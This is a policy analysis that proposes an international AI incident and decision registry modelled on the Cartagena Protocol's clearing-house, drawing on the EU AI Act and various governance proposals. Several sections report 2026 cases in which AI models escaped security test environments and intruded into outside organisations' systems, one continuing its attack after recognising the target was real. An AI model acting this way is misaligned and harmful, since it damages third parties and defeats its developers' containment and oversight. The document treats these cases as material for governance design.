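The OECD also intends to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to the monitor, which would give it some features of a decision registry. The OECD already has experience with government notices through its Global Portal on Product Recalls, which carries recall information from 47 jurisdictions and is one of the four systems the form drew on.

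### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes incident reporting compulsory. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, must report any serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

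The deadlines in the table run from when the provider learns of the incident, and the provider can send an incomplete report first. *Scheming in the wild* cites the 2-to-15-day range as an example of how slow even mandatory reporting can be.

Since August 2025, a separate reporting duty has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

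Neither duty creates a public register. Regulators hold the reports under confidentiality rules, and the Act does not oblige them to alert governments outside the EU. An official in Kenya whose ministry uses the same model would learn of a failure only if the company, the press or a European regulator disclosed it.

The Act's database of high-risk systems is more open. A provider must enter its name, the system's purpose, the EU countries where it is available, and whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. Public bodies that use such systems must also register and add a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Anyone can consult most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead.

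This database is the closest existing counterpart to a decision registry for AI, but most entries record a company's own declaration because, for most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance and no authority approves the system. A foreign regulator could learn from the database that a hiring tool is on sale in Spain, but not that a Spanish official had examined and approved it.

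Under the Act, the database and the duty to report incidents for high-risk systems were both due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the core high-risk rules for these uses until as late as December 2027. On either timetable, neither scheme could have produced many records by the end of 2026.

National registries could supply more of the missing material. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments create registries of AI models, and specifies which models they should include and what information they should contain.

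### The Global AI Observatory

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit, and researchers it published made the most detailed early proposal for international registries in 2023. The council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* complained that states had no comprehensive international registry of AI incidents.

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, July 2023) calls for a standard incident database and a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It suggests measuring those effects by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with a system and what is at stake. It also calls for incentives for whistleblowers, because companies keep much of the important work secret.

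The proposed observatory would follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, but work much faster. The IPCC is a better model for the observatory's planned annual report on AI than for an incident database, because the IPCC reviews published research, while an incident database depends on companies disclosing failures they may prefer to hide.

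The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), a submission to the UN's technology envoy that September, expanded the plan to four registries:

- adverse incidents;
- new, emerging and, where possible, anticipated applications;
- the history of AI systems, including testing, verification, updates and the experience of states that had deployed them;
- the origins of data, code and models.

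The history registry comes closest to the clearing-house's purpose. The Carnegie Council intended it for the many countries that lack the resources to evaluate AI systems themselves. They could have used it much as Ghana's regulator used foreign assessments of a modified soybean. It would have recorded what states learned from using a system, which is broader than a list of approvals. The council conceded that its outline left open how to keep such a body neutral and who would settle political and technical disputes.

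The observatory remains a proposal. Adam Day of the United Nations University mentioned it in a 2024 book. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI with the similar task of assessing evidence for governments. The panel's job is to synthesise research, so it does not replace the four registries.

### Treaty, UN and G20 proposals

In a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges, to which governments would add protocols on specific problems. The Cartagena Protocol was likewise added to a framework convention. Governments adopted the convention in 1992 and the Protocol eight years later, so this approach can secure broad agreement early but delay detailed reporting duties for years.

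Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) propose a plan centred on the United Nations in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries. The plan includes an international monitoring network through which participants would share information about the capabilities of advanced models and about safety incidents. Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share the relevant results.

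A UN platform mandated by the General Assembly would coordinate this work, and international conventions could gradually make states' duties binding. The plan also includes mutual recognition of test results for high-risk uses, so one country could rely on another's tests. This would bring the plan closer to a decision registry.

Zeng and colleagues cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024 to show the urgency. The figures come from the OECD monitor, so they reflect growth in press coverage as well as any real growth in harm. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since.

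The newest proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek one. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. One is that developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The others are human control of AI, independent checks on how developers manage risks, and beneficial use.

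The announcement sets no deadline for reporting and does not mention a registry. More detail may come soon, because the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government is proposing a firmer rule for domestic cyberattacks, in a bill that would require essential services to report serious ones within 24 hours. On AI, the government plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will negotiate without a domestic AI reporting law to offer as a template.

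The G20 includes both the United States and China. It also includes Argentina, Australia and Canada, which, like the United States, are not parties to the Cartagena Protocol. But most governments do not have their own seat in the G20.

Writers on AI governance have looked to many existing institutions for models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IPCC, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the physics laboratory CERN (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). No author appears to have proposed the Cartagena Protocol or its clearing-house as a model for AI, although ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, has asked whether AI-designed biology undermines the Protocol.

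## Applying the clearing-house design to AI

This section's part-by-part comparison is new. The facts about AI and some of the individual ideas come from existing sources, but none includes an assessment of how well the clearing-house's parts would fit AI.

### The danger of loose analogies

The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that many proposals for international AI institutions skip the details of treaty design and rely on "light and unreflexive analogies". This risks "inappropriate institutional mimicry", in which governments copy a familiar body that does not suit the new problem. Their earlier review, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, based on seven models.

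The similarities between modified organisms and AI models do not show that a form written for seeds can record useful facts about software. Both cross borders and carry uncertain risks, and many governments lack the staff to assess either. Zeng and colleagues include a table of lessons from other fields in their UN-centred plan. The lesson from climate governance is to strengthen scientific support and keep updating the governance model, which is sensible but does not help decide who must file which information.

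The best answer to the warning is to copy single functions of the treaty, not all of it. Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that many researchers reject copying any one institution whole, and that several proposals combine functions from different ones. Hatz adds that the differences between two technologies can make a comparison useful by showing which policies will not transfer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that the search for a single global AI institution had faded and that many people expected overlapping bodies instead. A database with one narrow function could fit among these bodies.

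The clearing-house depends on other parts of the Cartagena Protocol. It receives import decisions because other articles oblige governments to make them, and emergency contacts partly because a committee pursues governments that have not named one. An AI clearing-house that copied only the database would need another source of pressure on governments. Villalobos and Maas would keep a treaty. It would combine broad aims with detailed duties on points where states already agree, so that those duties would not have to wait years for a later protocol.

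### The 2026 test incidents

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually in an environment with no connection to the outside world. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during such tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

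Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. All four happened in tests that the same outside contractor built.

### What triggers a record

Advance informed agreement starts when an exporter plans a shipment, and the exporter must wait for the importing country's answer. But an AI company can put a model online and reach users in most countries on the same day. A government can order the company to block local users of a hosted service, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have downloaded. So a procedure for approving each country's "first import" would rarely start in time.

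The Protocol's commodity procedure transfers better to AI because a domestic decision triggers it, whether or not anyone plans a shipment. For AI, the trigger could be a government's decision to approve a model for use in hospitals, restrict it or order its withdrawal. Registration could be another domestic trigger, since *AI Model Registries* proposes requiring developers to register advanced models before public deployment.

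Neither trigger would have covered the 2026 cases, which happened during testing. The nearest match is Article 17, on organisms that escape across borders. It has no exemption for research, but the EU's AI Act does. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. An AI registry would do better to follow Article 17 and define reportable events by their effects.

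It would also need a lower threshold, because Article 17 covers only releases likely to cause significant harm. The most serious effect Anthropic identified in July was access to one organisation's credentials and several hundred rows of its data. An official could reasonably decide that this was not significant harm, even though it was a clear warning to other laboratories. One study in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which kinds of events they must report.

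### What counts as one model

A permanent code suits a modified plant because the inserted DNA can stay stable for generations. AI models change much more often. Developers update them, and other people copy or fine-tune them (train them further for a particular use). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) separates two questions that the EU's AI Act raises: when an updated system is still the same system, and when two copies or configurations count as one.

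A product name doesn't answer either question. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of China's DeepSeek-V4 models, treats the product name as a label for the access point, because several versions can run behind it. A file stored with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, identifies the version.

Adapted models are harder to trace. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who reuse them. Both groups named scattered registries and undocumented base models as the most critical barriers to tracing a model's ancestry, and only about 14% of each group used tools to trace it.

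A code with one part for the model family and another for the exact version would solve some of these problems. *AI Model Registries* would let developers group models into families and maintain information for only the most capable ones, which would reduce paperwork. Incident records need the exact version, because an entry for "Claude" would hide differences between models. In the July cases, an older Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. When Anthropic later reran parts of that test, the newer model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

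Someone who merges two models could join their codes, as plant breeders may when they cross two approved plants. But someone who adapts a downloaded model in private may never register the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes two partial remedies: watermarks that developers embed in a model's weights, and methods for inferring whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. *FLIPS* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, compares fingerprints to vehicle licence plates, which are fragile but work in the vast majority of cases.

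A small-scale system for identifying models already exists in medical AI. *AI Model Passport* (2025) describes a system that gives each model a verifiable digital identity, and several institutions have used it in a European cancer project. Those institutions had a reason to cooperate, but someone hiding a dangerous copy of a model would not.

### Who reports

Under the Protocol, a national authority can report a decision because the applicant has already given it the relevant information. AI companies usually hold such information themselves, so governments have to ask for it. Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered documents about the 2026 cases, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin cites. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that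 the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December.

In an AI version, companies would need to report to a national authority, which would check each report and publish a record. A focal point with no legal power over companies could publish little more than what they had already announced.

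Self-reporting is also weak against deliberate concealment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union developed biological weapons despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, and kept the programme hidden until defectors exposed it. Victims may not report an intrusion either, because they may not notice it. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

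Government testers can supply first-hand facts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of a Claude model on 4 August. Governments without such an institute would depend on penalties and outside checks. *AI Model Registries* proposes fining developers a percentage of their turnover and requiring businesses to verify that any advanced model they use is on the register. The second rule gives customers an incentive to notice missing entries, an incentive that the clearing-house's design lacks.

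### Deadlines

The Protocol allows 270 days for an import decision, and an AI company may replace a model in less time. One of the July cases involved Claude Mythos 5, and by September Anthropic was comparing it with its successor, Mythos 5.1. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals that would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They cite advice to revise these thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Protocol's Meeting of the Parties is held only about every two years, so an AI registry would have to leave technical definitions to a standing body.

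The 15-day limit for commodity decisions looks more practical. Anthropic would have met it easily. It began its search on 23 July, identified the three cases by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But 15 days is too long in an emergency, because an organisation whose credentials have leaked needs to know within hours.

The longest delay was in discovering the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic did not find it until August because its first automated search had missed some of the records. A duty to search test records regularly could shorten such a delay, which a reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot do.

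Quick reports also contain mistakes. In July the company described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). In September it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An incident form should let the filer mark a cause as provisional and add dated corrections. The Protocol's 30-day rule for reporting changed import decisions is a partial precedent.

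### Confidential details

The Protocol's rules on commercial secrets would transfer fairly well to AI models, because an authority could withhold a model's training data or design and still publish the basic facts about the model and its risks.

Security details are a different problem because an account of how a model broke into a system could help someone else do the same, and naming the victim could invite further attacks. In July Anthropic withheld most of its test transcripts to protect the affected organisations. The Protocol forbids secrecy about emergency response plans, but an AI registry would need an exception for a plan that reveals an unrepaired flaw.

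One solution is to add a restricted annex to the public record for the authorities that need it, which the clearing-house lacks. The annex would need secure storage and access rules, and a database of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Governments might also refuse to share with rivals. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more transparency about AI if officials believe the risks are greater. Time limits on secrecy would help, with details made public once the affected organisations have repaired the flaws.

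### If the main AI producers stay out

Producer countries that don't join an AI registry might still send it useful notices of their decisions without the reasons behind them, as the United States did with the clearing-house. The missing reasons would matter more for AI, because an importing country can grow a modified crop in its own trial plots, while a regulator testing a foreign company's hosted model cannot inspect its weights or internal test records. Membership would not guarantee disclosure either, since some Parties to the Protocol have also left out their assessments.

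Countries with large markets could get information from companies whose governments don't take part by making reporting a condition of sale. Villalobos and Maas suggest tying market access to international standards, and some of AI's benefits to compliance with a treaty. Wasil and colleagues found a similar incentive in existing agreements, since the bodies that oversee nuclear energy and chemical weapons also help members with peaceful uses. Smaller countries have less leverage over companies and would gain most from acting together.

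Rival blocs might create separate information exchanges. Villalobos and Maas describe a possible treaty on model safety among the United States and its allies, and another among countries of the Global South, perhaps led by China, with stronger duties to share benefits. A shared identifier could still link the records in both exchanges, as the OECD's plant codes do for Parties and non-Parties.

### An imagined incident record

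If an AI registry had existed in 2026 and the United States had belonged to it, the United States would have had to file the record. Article 17 places that duty on the country with jurisdiction over the release, and Anthropic is an American company. The facts below come from Anthropic's disclosures, but the record and its access rules are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
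| Contact | US focal point and a 24-hour emergency contact | Anyone |
| Company and models | Anthropic; version codes for four Claude models, including an internal research model | Anyone |
| Event | Models in security tests reached the internet and entered outside systems without authorisation | Anyone |
| Dates | First case in January 2026; discoveries in July and August | Anyone |
| Cause | Misconfigured test environment; September correction adds faults in the models' behaviour | Anyone |
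| Affected organisations | Names and countries | Authorities in those countries |
| Technical evidence | Test transcripts and signs of intrusion | Authorities that need it, until repairs are complete |
| Advice | Check that test environments are closed and monitor them during tests | Anyone |

The system would immediately alert the emergency contacts in countries with affected organisations. It would also send the advice to countries where companies build or test advanced models, since those companies might use the same contractor or have made the same mistake. Other governments would receive an ordinary notice.

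A regulator in Brazil, for example, could ask local laboratories to check their test environments and say whether they used the same contractor. If a Brazilian organisation were among the victims, its security staff could use the restricted fields to look for damage. The record would be a poor reason to ban Claude from Brazilian offices, because Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and the models ran in these tests without the cyber safeguards the company adds to its public products. The regulator would have to rely on Anthropic's account of this unless an independent investigator confirmed it. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the registry could link to the findings.

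A real entry from the same month shows what the extra fields would add. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response* (2026) summarises press coverage of a test escape without naming the company, the model or the victim, so an official could not tell from it whom to call or what to check. The summary, which was generated by software, also places the system in a "regulatory sandbox", a legal scheme in which companies try out products under official supervision. This was apparently a mistake for a closed test environment.

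### An imagined restriction record

As an invented example, suppose a health regulator tests a general-purpose model and finds that it often underestimates how urgently patients need care when they describe their symptoms in the local language. The regulator bars hospitals from using the model to decide who sees a doctor first.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and contact | Health regulator, with a named official | Anyone |
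| Model | Family code and the exact version tested | Anyone |
| Decision | Prohibited for deciding which hospital patients to see first; other uses unaffected | Anyone |
| Reasons | Summary of the tests and the error rate in each language | Anyone |
| Assessment | Full test report without patient data or trade secrets | Anyone |
| Review | In six months, or when the developer releases a new version | Anyone |

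The regulator would file this record itself within 15 days, and every other member would receive a notice. A health ministry elsewhere could check whether its hospitals use the same version, ask for the test questions and repeat the test in its own languages. The ministry should not simply copy the ban, because the model may perform well in another language or with different hospital procedures.

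The clearing-house's design works much better for the restriction record than for the incident record. For the restriction, the regulator knows what it decided and why, the decision has a clear date, and almost everything in the record can be public. The incident record depends on a company to discover and disclose the facts, and it needs a restricted annex and much faster alerts.

The restriction record has weaknesses of its own. A product update could make it obsolete within weeks, and hospital staff might not notice because the product name stays the same. If the government had acted on national security grounds, it might publish the decision without its reasons, leaving other regulators little to assess. These records would also be scarce while so few governments make such decisions.
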